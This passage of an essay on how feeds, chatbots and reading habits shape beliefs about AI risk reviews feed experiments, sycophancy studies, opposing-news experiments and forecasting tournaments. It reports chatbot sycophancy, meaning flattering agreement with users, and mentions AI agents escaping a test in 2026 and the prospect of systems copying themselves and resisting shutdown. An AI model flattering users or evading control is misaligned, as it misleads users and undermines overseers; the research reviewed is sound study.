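Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm for people whose follow lists it may already have shaped, as did the half of the X experiment that found no effect. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect when they introduced the algorithm to people who had been avoiding it. These findings are compatible if an algorithm has most of its influence early on.

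Follow lists don't explain Nyhan and colleagues' result, because their experiment reduced posts from friends and pages that people had chosen. A simpler explanation is that people don't forget an argument when they stop seeing it. A Facebook user who has heard the case for her party for ten years still knows it after three months of seeing it less often. Persuasive arguments theory, which emphasizes new arguments, would predict the same thing.

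The experiments also measured different outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on current events but not in hostility towards the other party. Piccardi and colleagues did find changes in hostility, but they had removed nearly all the most hostile posts, a much more targeted change than switching between X's two feeds. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert similarly said that adjusting the balance of political views in a feed often does little, while reducing animosity has a measurable effect.

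The Facebook and X results on opinions are closer than they first appear. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The effect on X was 0.12, so a slightly smaller one could have gone undetected on Facebook.

All these experiments also changed only a limited number of people's feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking can influence people indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of posts and so changing what users write. If jokes about doom get more attention than careful arguments, people who want an audience will write more jokes, and even Owen's chronological feed will contain more of them. An experiment that changes only Owen's feed can't detect that effect.

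Exposure may also narrow before opinions change. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulated 500 people who averaged the opinions they found acceptable and sometimes swapped an account they disagreed with for one they agreed with. When the system recommended posts close to each person's existing opinion, the network tended to split into like-minded clusters before opinions moved apart. This shows how an experiment that measures opinions for a few weeks could find no effect while people's sources were becoming less varied. The simulated people follow simple rules, though, so the result isn't evidence about X or Facebook.

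### How the question shapes a chatbot's answer

A feed shows people posts they didn't ask for, whereas a chatbot's answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. Ruth might ask, "Why do so many AI researchers ignore the danger?", while Owen might ask, "Why do people fall for AI doom?" Each question takes the disputed point for granted. A chatbot could answer both questions accurately and helpfully and still leave Ruth with an account of the researchers' bad incentives and Owen with one of the psychology of panic.

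*Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users even when agreement isn't warranted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several behaviours that researchers have described with the word, including accepting false claims, supporting a user's political views and failing to question how the user has framed a situation. The last is probably the greatest risk for Ruth and Owen, because an answer can give a one-sided selection of facts even when every sentence in it is true.

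Experiments have found that agreement from a chatbot affects people's judgement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies in which 1,604 participants considered personal conflicts. In one, people read a scenario and then a reply that either took their side or matched what most people thought. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The supportive replies made people more convinced they were right, by about 62% with the written scenarios and 25% in the live conversations. The supportive chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did at the time.

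A quarrel with a friend differs from a dispute about AI because people know things about their own quarrels that the chatbot doesn't, and they have a personal stake in being right. But a chatbot's agreement can also affect more general opinions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) cites research that found sycophantic AI makes people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme.

People who learn something true should often become more confident, so confidence alone doesn't show that someone has gone wrong. A puzzle with a known answer makes a better test. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule while receiving different kinds of feedback, so the researchers could compare how sure people became with whether they had found the rule. No experiment can make that comparison for p(doom), because nobody knows the answer.

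Leading questions could cause two people's estimates of AI risk to diverge. Suppose Ruth and Owen both start with a p(doom) of 10%. Ruth asks a chatbot for five reasons to worry, and Owen asks the same chatbot for five reasons not to. Both find the reasons fairly good, so each reason raises Ruth's odds by a factor of 1.5 and lowers Owen's by the same factor. Over five reasons, that compounds to a factor of about 7.6, which leaves Ruth at 46% and Owen at 1.4%.

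They mistakenly treat the reasons as a fair sample. If the chatbot can produce five plausible reasons for either view, getting five for one view is no evidence for it. One of the reasons might still contain a fact that Owen didn't know and that should change his mind, but he needs to weigh it against the facts he would have learned by asking Ruth's question.

### Asking a chatbot for the other side

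The same ability makes chatbots useful for finding opposing arguments. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes three kinds of chatbot. One agreed with users, another presented several perspectives without taking a side, and the third questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. An analysis of the replies and participants' answers about them confirmed that each chatbot behaved as intended. Developers can therefore make a chatbot challenge people, and users can ask for the same thing in a sentence.

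This check showed only that the chatbot was challenging its users, not that its counterarguments were good. Someone would have to ask sceptics whether it had put their case well. A chatbot's version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also second-hand and might leave out a premise, as Alexander's reply to their forecasting claim did.

People may not want the challenge either. The two studies of personal conflicts found that flattering chatbots encourage dependence. The title of the study with three chatbots suggests that people who get used to an agreeable chatbot can find conversations with other people harder. If that applies to arguments about AI, a month of agreeable chats could leave Ruth less willing to have lunch with one of Owen's colleagues.

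AI search tools add another filter because they condense several web pages into a single answer, while an ordinary search engine at least shows a list of competing headlines. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that the order of search results can influence political beliefs, and also studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles in Google's results. Those findings concern lists of links, so they don't settle what happens when a reader sees only a summary. Even when a summary links to its sources, the reader can't tell from those links which pages the system left out.

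The companies that build chatbots also influence which arguments their chatbots can draw on. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Musk publicly asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant things that were politically incorrect but true. Asking several chatbots the same question may give some protection from choices like this, but the protection is limited if the systems learned from much the same text, because they will then tend to make the same errors.

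As an easy precaution, Owen could open two separate chatbot conversations, ask in one for the best case that AI will cause a catastrophe and in the other for the best case that it won't, and keep his own opinion out of both. He could then ask who makes each argument and read what those people wrote.

### How far the findings apply to AI risk

None of these experiments measured posts, videos or answers about AI risk. The feed experiments were mostly about American politics, where people have had years to form their views and can take cues from a party.

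Some of these findings should carry over to AI. X's system scores posts by predicted engagement whatever the subject, and users keep following accounts after they change their feed settings, whether those accounts belong to AI researchers or conservative activists. Another finding was that X shows fewer posts from news organisations and more from activists. If that still holds, people who follow AI on the platform will see more campaigning and less reporting, which would fit Franzen's remark about how imminent the end seemed on X in September 2026.

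The direction of the effect doesn't carry over to AI risk. A feed that favours conservative posts could favour either side of the AI debate, since warnings and mockery can both attract replies. The size is uncertain too. Views on AI risk may be easier to change because many people have only just formed them, but most people's feeds probably contain few posts on the subject. On Facebook in 2020, all political content together made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

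Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a method that could fill part of this gap. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, they ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. An AI agent with one of 14 invented personalities controlled each account, deciding what to like and whom to follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed these accounts more posts that were toxic, political or right-leaning. It amplified right-leaning posts for both left- and right-leaning accounts, and reduced left-leaning posts for right-leaning ones.

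Researchers could use the same method to study exposure to arguments about AI risk. They could give some accounts Ruth's interests and others Owen's, start them all with equally mixed follow lists, and count the distinct arguments for high and low risk that reach each account over several months. This would let them estimate the gap between the two selection probabilities, which Ruth can't do from her own feed. It wouldn't show how much the gap changes anyone's p(doom), because the accounts have fixed personalities and no opinions to change.

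## Whether reading opposing sources changes what people believe

To correct a one-sided information diet, Ruth could subscribe to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter and Owen could read MIRI's essays, but this may not change what either of them believes. Field's five-minute texts hardly changed the views of the machine learning experts who read them. Researchers have tested much more exposure to opposing sources on American voters. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, has had people with opposing views on AI risk argue with each other for weeks or months.

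### Three experiments with American voters

The table compares three field experiments in which people followed political sources they would normally have avoided.

| | Twitter, 2017 | Facebook | Cable news, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing source | Posts by politicians, commentators, media and non-profit groups | Posts by news outlets | CNN's evening programmes |
| Amount | 24 posts a day for a month | Whatever the feed showed | About 6 hours a week for four weeks |
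| What changed | Republicans became more conservative | Feelings about the other party | Beliefs about current events, ratings of Trump |
| What did not | Democrats' policy views | Political opinions | Views on policing, climate change and race |

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, studied 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. Republicans got an account that shared posts by liberals, and Democrats got one that shared posts by conservatives. The researchers used weekly quizzes to check that people were reading the posts.

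Republicans who received the offer moved 0.12 points in a conservative direction on a seven-point scale of policy views. Democrats moved 0.02 points in a liberal direction, which could easily be chance. For Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly, Bail and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.60 points. They attribute the whole group's shift to these 53 people, assuming that the posts affected nobody else. This method would produce a larger estimate even if everyone who followed the account had reacted equally, so the 0.60 figure does not show that closer reading causes a stronger reaction.

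The researchers could not tell why Republicans moved away from the views they were reading. The posts may have annoyed them, but just seeing more politics than usual might have had the same effect. The researchers last surveyed participants at the end of the month, so they don't know whether the shift lasted.

In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets with political leanings opposed to their own and left them free to ignore the posts. The offer substantially changed which news sites people visited, and those who saw opposing news felt less negative about the other party. He found no effect on their political opinions.

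Facebook's algorithm also made subscribing to opposing outlets less effective, because it was less likely to show people those outlets' posts. The American Economic Association points out in its summary of the study that cable television doesn't do this, so a liberal who watches MSNBC still gets Fox News in the package. Ruth would therefore do better to get a sceptical newsletter by email than to follow its writers on a social platform. The emails will also keep arriving until she cancels them, whereas the paid experiments stopped after a month.

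The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid people for far more of their attention. They told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of the conservative channel Fox News and very little of CNN, which leans left. They recruited 763 viewers who were willing to switch. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they paid 304 of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN and left the other 459 to their usual habits. The paid viewers had to pass quizzes on the programmes to get their money, and on average they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

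The participants had been watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Three days after the payments stopped, the CNN group supported voting by mail more than the other group did and was more doubtful that the Trump campaign was taking serious precautions against COVID-19 at its rallies. Its members were also more likely to think that Fox would not discuss a mistake by Trump. They rated Trump about 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", but Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted in the presidential election.

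Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that two months later the viewers had almost completely returned to their old habits and opinions.

### Learning what the usual source left out

Broockman and Kalla attribute their results to *partisan coverage filtering*, in which outlets choose which facts to report according to whether those facts help their side. This differs from slant, where outlets report the same event but describe it differently. During the experiment, Fox told its viewers almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries. CNN gave much less coverage than Fox to Trump's success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalise relations.

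Suppose ten important events happen in a month, five that embarrass one party and five that embarrass the other. If each party's channel reports all five that embarrass its opponents and only one that embarrasses its own side, a loyal viewer learns of six events and can learn of the other four by switching channels. If both channels reported all ten but described them differently, switching would give the viewer a new point of view but no new facts.

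Filtering probably doesn't account for the whole effect. People who watched CNN also watched less Fox, so the experiment can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. Some of the changes look more like the result of watching less Fox. For example, viewers became less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, a subject Fox covered heavily. Reduced exposure to Fox would also help explain why the changes faded when people went back to it. Broockman and Kalla say that a favourite network continually "replenishes" its viewers' partisan beliefs.

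The viewers didn't necessarily end up with a more accurate picture overall, either. Broockman and Kalla, as quoted by Truth or Fiction, wrote that they did not assume either network was more objective. Someone who switched completely would exchange Fox's gaps for CNN's. The researchers studied Fox viewers because Trump was president and they could afford to test only one direction, so their results don't show how CNN viewers would respond to a month of Fox.

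Writers on AI risk can filter facts in the same way. Someone on Ruth's forum could have described the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 without mentioning that some of the guardrails were off. A sceptical writer could have mentioned the guardrails but ignored the next incident. Ruth and Owen would then disagree partly because they knew different facts, and each could learn the missing ones from the other's usual sources.

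### Hostile posts and full coverage

The choice of source may help explain why the Twitter experiment pushed Republicans further from the opposing side's views and the CNN experiment did not. Bail and colleagues exposed people to prominent figures, who tend to hold more extreme views than ordinary voters. A short post can also make an accusation without giving much evidence. Someone who read every post, at 15 seconds each, would have spent about three hours reading over the month, compared with about 23 hours of viewing for the average CNN viewer.

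The Facebook experiment only partly fits this explanation. Posts from the other side's news outlets made people less hostile to the other party but did not change their opinions. People scrolling past headlines may find the other side's press more reasonable than they expected, but learn little about what it reports.

The results also differ less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. The clearest changes among the CNN viewers were in beliefs about that month's events, whereas the Twitter survey measured general policy views. On general questions such as policing and climate change, 23 hours of CNN had little effect. Poliscidata's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* summarises Broockman and Kalla's 2025 *Journal of Politics* paper in similarly limited terms: people learned about the topics CNN covered, and their attitudes on those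 topics became more moderate.

Nguyen thinks exposure to opposing sources is useless or harmful once people have learned to distrust outsiders. The CNN experiment is some evidence against this, because the viewers had heard Trump attack CNN for years and still learned from it. However, everyone in the experiment had agreed beforehand to watch, so the most distrustful people may have declined to take part.

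The viewers' opinion of Fox got worse, but their opinion of CNN did not improve. Peterson and Kagalwala argue in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* that people dislike the other side's media partly because of inaccurate stereotypes about outlets they rarely see, and that exposure can correct this. A month of CNN apparently wasn't enough for the Fox viewers. But people can learn facts from a source they still dislike, so Ruth doesn't have to trust sceptics before she reads them.

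None of the three experiments compared hostile posts with full coverage while holding the audience and amount of time constant. The evidence still gives Owen some reason to prefer a long report on an AI incident to an account that posts ten warnings a day.

### A four-month tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on AI or another threat. Others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. FRI offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other people's forecasts.

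The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Even among the most active participants, few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

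Some participants doubted that the format gave people much chance to persuade each other. In the comments under the announcement, one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten most of their own reasoning. Another said they had never seen written comment threads change anyone's mind and had wanted to set up calls. A commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical.

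Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought because nobody could embarrass them over a forecast for 2100. They found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated other participants' forecasts of AI risk. That could be a sign of an epistemic bubble, but anyone with an unusually high estimate who assumes that others agree with them will make the same error, whatever they have been reading.

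### Eight weeks of studying the other side

Critics of the tournament offered other explanations. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the case for AI risk and couldn't absorb it while also working on a dozen other questions. Some participants concerned about AI risk were just as unfamiliar with the other side. Peter McCluskey wrote that after so much time on LessWrong he had mostly forgotten that smart people regarded recent AI advances as hype, and was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

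FRI tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptical participants, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

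The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the organisers asked them to summarise each other's views. Participants also argued on an online forum. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Only the sceptics had the extra reading and question sessions, so the project was a better test of whether the case for worry persuades sceptics than of the reverse.

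Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptical, average | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, average | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned median was still about 170 times the sceptical one, down from 250 times at the start.

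Even this small change came partly from events outside the project. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Only one of the six cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. FRI had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the discussions, so it couldn't measure how much the discussions contributed.

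### What the two groups still disagreed about

Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the groups still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other side's best arguments much as that side did. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence that the groups had engaged with each other's case, though some participants still felt misunderstood.

The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates together. They forecast the answers to 33 questions about such events and estimated how each answer would change their view of the long-term risk. One of the best questions was whether an independent testing group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

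Part of the reason is that a consistent sceptic's current estimate has to equal the average of her possible future estimates. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can't expect more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%. If she thought she was likely to be persuaded, she should already have raised her estimate.

The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

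Some sceptics argued that killing every human would be very hard, even for a hostile AI. This argument explains only a little of the gap. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of people before 2100, the medians were still 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the other group.

The two groups' numbers reflected different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that long chains of theoretical reasoning were a good guide to the future. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. More facts about AI won't easily settle which starting point is better.

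The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is at least a step in that direction, although escaping is not the same as agents copying themselves and resisting shutdown. Nobody appears to have published new estimates from the 22 participants since then.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an article on a report from September 2025, checks the earlier tournament's short-range forecasts. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions with known answers, however, accuracy was almost unrelated to people's estimates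 of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. This supports the sceptics' expectation of slow change on most subjects, though that expectation led them to underestimate AI progress.

These results give sceptics good reason to expect faster progress, but weaker reason to adopt the concerned group's view of the danger. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a panel that follows experts' predictions about AI over time. It could show whether their views change as events unfold, but without random assignment it couldn't show whether reading the other side caused the change.

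### Why so little changed

If people disagree about AI risk only because they have read different arguments, sharing all of those arguments should lead them to agree. Suppose Ruth and Owen both start with a p(doom) of 5%, and then Ruth moves to 25% and Owen to 1% because of what they read. If they then share all their arguments, and each gives the other's arguments as much weight as the other did, both will end up at about 6%.

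The table compares this with two other explanations for the same gap. In the second row, Ruth started at 20% and Owen at 1.3% because of their general assumptions, and their reading made little difference. In the third, both started at 5%, but each gives the other's arguments a tenth of their proper weight. All three calculations multiply the odds by a factor for each person's arguments and assume that the two sets of arguments don't overlap.

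| Why they disagree | Ruth after the exchange | Owen after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Different reading | 6% | 6% |
| Mostly different starting assumptions | 20% | 1.3% |
| Different reading, plus distrust | 22% | 1.2% |

FRI's participants are very different from the first row, which is good evidence that unfamiliar arguments were not the main cause of disagreement for people like them. But the other two rows are so similar that we can't tell from the size of the change whether starting assumptions or distrust kept the groups from agreeing.

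Most participants in each of the project's groups said they were satisfied with the other group, which doesn't suggest an echo chamber. The sceptics objected to a type of argument, and they could have raised the same objection to theories from their own side. However, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a change of mind by someone whose reasoning participants trust would suggest that important new information had appeared. If so, Ruth might learn more from a concerned friend who has lowered his estimate than from another sceptical essay.

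Small changes are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed said their project had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds, which is progress that a single probability wouldn't capture.

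FRI's results may also understate how much exposure to opposing views changes most people's beliefs. The sceptics had kept their estimates below 1% in a tournament that paid people to persuade them, and FRI chose the concerned participants partly for their ability to defend their view. Anyone easily persuaded by the opposing case had probably changed sides before the project began. Many of the newcomers at the Harvard event raised their estimates after one evening, which suggests that people are easier to persuade when the subject is new to them.

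Timing could also explain why the Fox viewers learned so much more than the forecasters. CNN was reporting events from that same month, so viewers couldn't have heard about them before. Most of the arguments in FRI's project were years old, and many participants already had replies to them.

On this account, what Ruth and Owen should read depends on what they already know. Owen has seen the case for worry presented mostly as a joke, so even a ten-year-old explanation of why an AI system might resist shutdown could be new to him. Ruth has known the standard objections since her course, so she would probably learn more from a sceptic's report on what happened this year when hospitals and offices tried to use AI.

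## How to record one's exposure and sample what is missing

Ruth and Owen need to know what is in their information diets before they can correct them. Each line of an *exposure log* records an argument a person encountered, the conclusion it supports, its author, the source the author drew on, how the argument reached the person, and whether the person went looking for it.

### A week of entries

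This is an invented week from Ruth's log. "Higher" and "lower" refer to the risk of catastrophe.

| Argument | Supports | Author | Route | Author's source | Sought out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents have already escaped from a test | Higher | Dana | Forum front page | OpenAI's report | No |
| AI agents have already escaped from a test | Higher | Priya | Newsletter | Dana's post | No |
| AI agents have already escaped from a test | Higher | Sam | Group chat | Priya's newsletter | No |
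| A system will resist shutdown whatever its goal | Higher | Lena | Forum front page | *Superintelligence* | No |
| A system will resist shutdown whatever its goal | Higher | Course leader | Video call | *Superintelligence* | No |
| Companies in a race will cut corners | Higher | Tom | Group chat | Interview with a former employee | No |
| Hospitals and offices adopt new tools slowly | Lower | Tom | Forum post rebutting it | *AI as Normal Technology* | No |
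| Developers can test systems before release | Lower | An AI company | Web search | The company's own tests | Yes |

Ruth met three distinct arguments for a higher risk this week and two for a lower one, though she might remember six reasons to worry and two reasons not to. The three entries about escaped agents all go back to one report, so the effective number of sources is well below eight. She met one of the arguments for a lower risk in a rebuttal, and the other came from a company with a product to sell. An obvious next step is to read *AI as Normal Technology* herself.

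Owen's log would have a different problem, because he would often have nothing to write in the first column. Many of the posts he sees about catastrophe are screenshots with a joke above them. If he saw thirty such posts in a month and found only four arguments in them, he would have to admit that he hadn't yet considered the case for worry.

Both of them should fill in the log on the day they come across an argument, because people quickly forget how a source reached them. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) asked Facebook users about the last news page they had followed. About 70% said they couldn't remember it, and only 8% of the rest named the right page.

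### Whether seeing the record changes what people read

Several research groups have built tools that keep a similar record automatically, but for political news rather than AI. In *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget* (2013), Munson, Lee and Resnick tested Balancer, a browser extension that scored people's visits to news sites by each site's usual political leaning. It showed a cartoon man on a tightrope who tipped further as the reading became more one-sided, and it suggested sites from the centre or the other side. A control group waited 28 days for this feedback.

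Among the roughly 600 participants who had been reading mostly left-leaning sites, those who got the feedback moved 0.28 points to the right on an 11-point scale, while the control group moved 0.15 points. The difference was statistically significant but small. For a typical reader among these 600, who visited news sites about 187 times in four weeks, it amounted to about four extra visits to a strongly right-leaning site.

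Only about 40 participants had been reading mostly right-leaning sites. Those who got the feedback moved 0.99 points to the left and those who didn't moved 0.83, a difference that could easily be chance. The large shift in the control group suggests that some of them had an unusual month before they joined. Everyone in the study had chosen to install a tool for balancing their reading, so most people would probably respond less to the feedback.

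An earlier version of the extension tracked only the stories people opened from Digg and Reddit, two sites where users vote on links. Of the 178 people who installed it, six opened enough stories to complete the experiment. Ruth would make a similar mistake if she logged only her forum reading and left out newsletters and conversations.

Seeing one's own bubble may not help at all. In *Me, My Echo Chamber, and I*, Gillani, Yuan and colleagues (2018) showed 93 Twitter users a map of politically active accounts and asked them to find themselves on it. Over the next three weeks, the variety of accounts they followed changed no more than it did for 81 users the researchers never contacted. Participants whose map was coloured by political leaning became more convinced that their contacts agreed with them, but three weeks later they followed less varied accounts than people who had seen a grey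 map. The difference was tiny and based on only 53 people, so it may be due to chance. Gillani and colleagues suggest that admitting the imbalance may have felt like dealing with it.

Two other studies had more encouraging results but tested less. Eslami, Soliman and Karahalios (2024), in *Breaking Political Filter Bubbles via Social Comparison*, showed nine Twitter users how their feeds compared with what other people were reading. Seven had said beforehand that they didn't want to change how much opposing content they read. Afterwards, five of the nine wanted to change it, but the study didn't track what they read next. *HearHere* (2024) reports that users of an AI-based news site split their reading almost evenly between articles they agreed with and articles they didn't. That study lasted three days, which is too short to show a lasting habit.

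Braghieri and colleagues' experiment, with more than 3,000 people, helps explain why feedback alone does so little. Some participants saw a menu of twelve news outlets from across the political spectrum, along with the outlets they already followed, and could follow or unfollow each one with a click. They received no new information, but 71% changed which outlets they followed, and they added an average of 1.9 outlets. Another group received reliability ratings for the outlets but no menu, and added an average of only 0.09.

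Across all the groups that got the menu, the average slant of the outlets people followed fell by 0.24 standard deviations. Adding information about slant to the menu made little difference, perhaps because participants already had a fairly accurate idea of their own slant. They were much worse at judging reliability, and adding reliability ratings to the menu did improve their choices. Four weeks later, participants had dropped only 5% of the outlets they had added. The researchers didn't test slant information without a menu, so the experiment can't show whether it would have worked by itself.

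This suggests that Ruth could end each month of logging by choosing two newsletters from a list that covers several camps and subscribing on the spot. The choice of newsletters on the list would matter a great deal, because in the four weeks after the Facebook users saw the menu, only 6.3% of those who got it without extra information added an outlet that wasn't on it.

An equal number of entries on each side isn't the right goal for a log. CJR's *The Business of Balance* (2025) makes a related criticism of Ground News, a site that labels the political leaning of each story's coverage. It argues that how far a story departs from other coverage doesn't measure how accurate it is. The article also describes a study in which more than 1,200 Ground News subscribers read four stories that one side of the press had mostly ignored. Three didn't change the subscribers' views. The fourth, about limits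 on Cuban refugees under President Biden, made Republican subscribers more supportive of open refugee policies. Filling a gap in one's reading can therefore change one's view, but often it won't.

### Drawing a sample from each position

A log can't contain arguments that never reached its owner. To find those, Ruth needs a way of choosing what to read that doesn't depend on her friends' recommendations or her own taste. She could use this procedure:

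1. List the main positions on the question, including those that reject the question.
2. For each position, ask two or three people who hold it which piece makes the best case, and choose one of the pieces they name.
3. Collect about twenty other pieces that argue for the same position, number them, and have a random number generator pick two.
4. Decide how many pieces to read before starting, and read them all.

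Published taxonomies of arguments can help fill in the list of positions. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. It then describes four ways one of them could fail. In a *technical plateau*, scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. In the *alignment* story, powerful systems have goals that lead them to spare people, and in the *oversight* story, people reliably detect and disable systems without such goals. For each story, Ruth could look for one piece by someone who believes it and one by someone who doubts it.

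This taxonomy is also slanted. Cappelen and colleagues say their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. The taxonomy has no obvious place for the argument that AI will become powerful but spread slowly through hospitals and offices. Ruth should therefore add a category for arguments that don't fit.

AI Impacts sorts its counterarguments by the step they dispute: that advanced AI will pursue goals, that those goals will be bad, or that AI with bad goals will take over. In one entry, Katja Grace responds to the worry that leaving a single value out of an AI system's goals could ruin the future. She compares this to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never do, and AI systems might learn human values just as well. The BlueDot readings lacked this kind of argument.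 Grace presents her list as arguments that occurred to her, not as a full review of the literature, so it is also a selected sample.

Swoboda and colleagues name three sceptical arguments, including the "checkpoints for intervention" argument, which holds that people will have several chances to step in before a catastrophe. But they put little weight on whether their versions match what any particular critic wrote. Ruth could use their categories and then read critics they cite, such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the philosopher David Thorstad. She would have to search interviews and blogs as well as journals.

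The table gives some works that could go on the list, including Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which sets out the case for worry as a series of premises.

| Position | Works to include |
|---|---|
| People will probably lose control of advanced AI | MIRI's *The Problem*; Carlsmith's report |
| Developers can make advanced AI safe enough | Beren Millidge's posts on the Gyges list; AI Impacts' counterarguments |
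| Society will absorb AI at its own pace | *AI as Normal Technology*; *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* |
| Talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms | Bender and Muldowney's *Six Problems*; Lennard's article on doomsaying |
| Falling behind is the greater danger | Marc Andreessen's essays |

Asking people who hold a position helps Ruth avoid pieces that are well known only because her own side enjoys rebutting them. But people who share a view often recommend the same few texts, so the random picks help her find less famous arguments. If 30% of the pieces for a position contain a particular argument, two random picks will miss it 49% of the time, and five will miss it 17% of the time. Picking at random can't correct a poor list. If Ruth collects all twenty pieces from links on her forum, she will be sampling what its members chose to link to.

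Deciding in advance how many pieces to read stops her from quitting at a convenient moment. Suppose half the sceptical pieces on her list are weak, and she lets herself stop at the first weak one. She then has a 94% chance of stopping within four pieces, and the last one she reads will be weak. Owen could do the same with the case for worry.

Ruth will read fifteen pieces, three for each of five positions. Reading the same number for each gives her a similar chance of learning the arguments for every position, but it doesn't mean the positions are equally likely to be right or equally popular. She has to judge separately how far the arguments should move her p(doom).

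### Estimating how many arguments remain unseen

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. The same method, called *capture and recapture*, can estimate how many arguments a search has missed.

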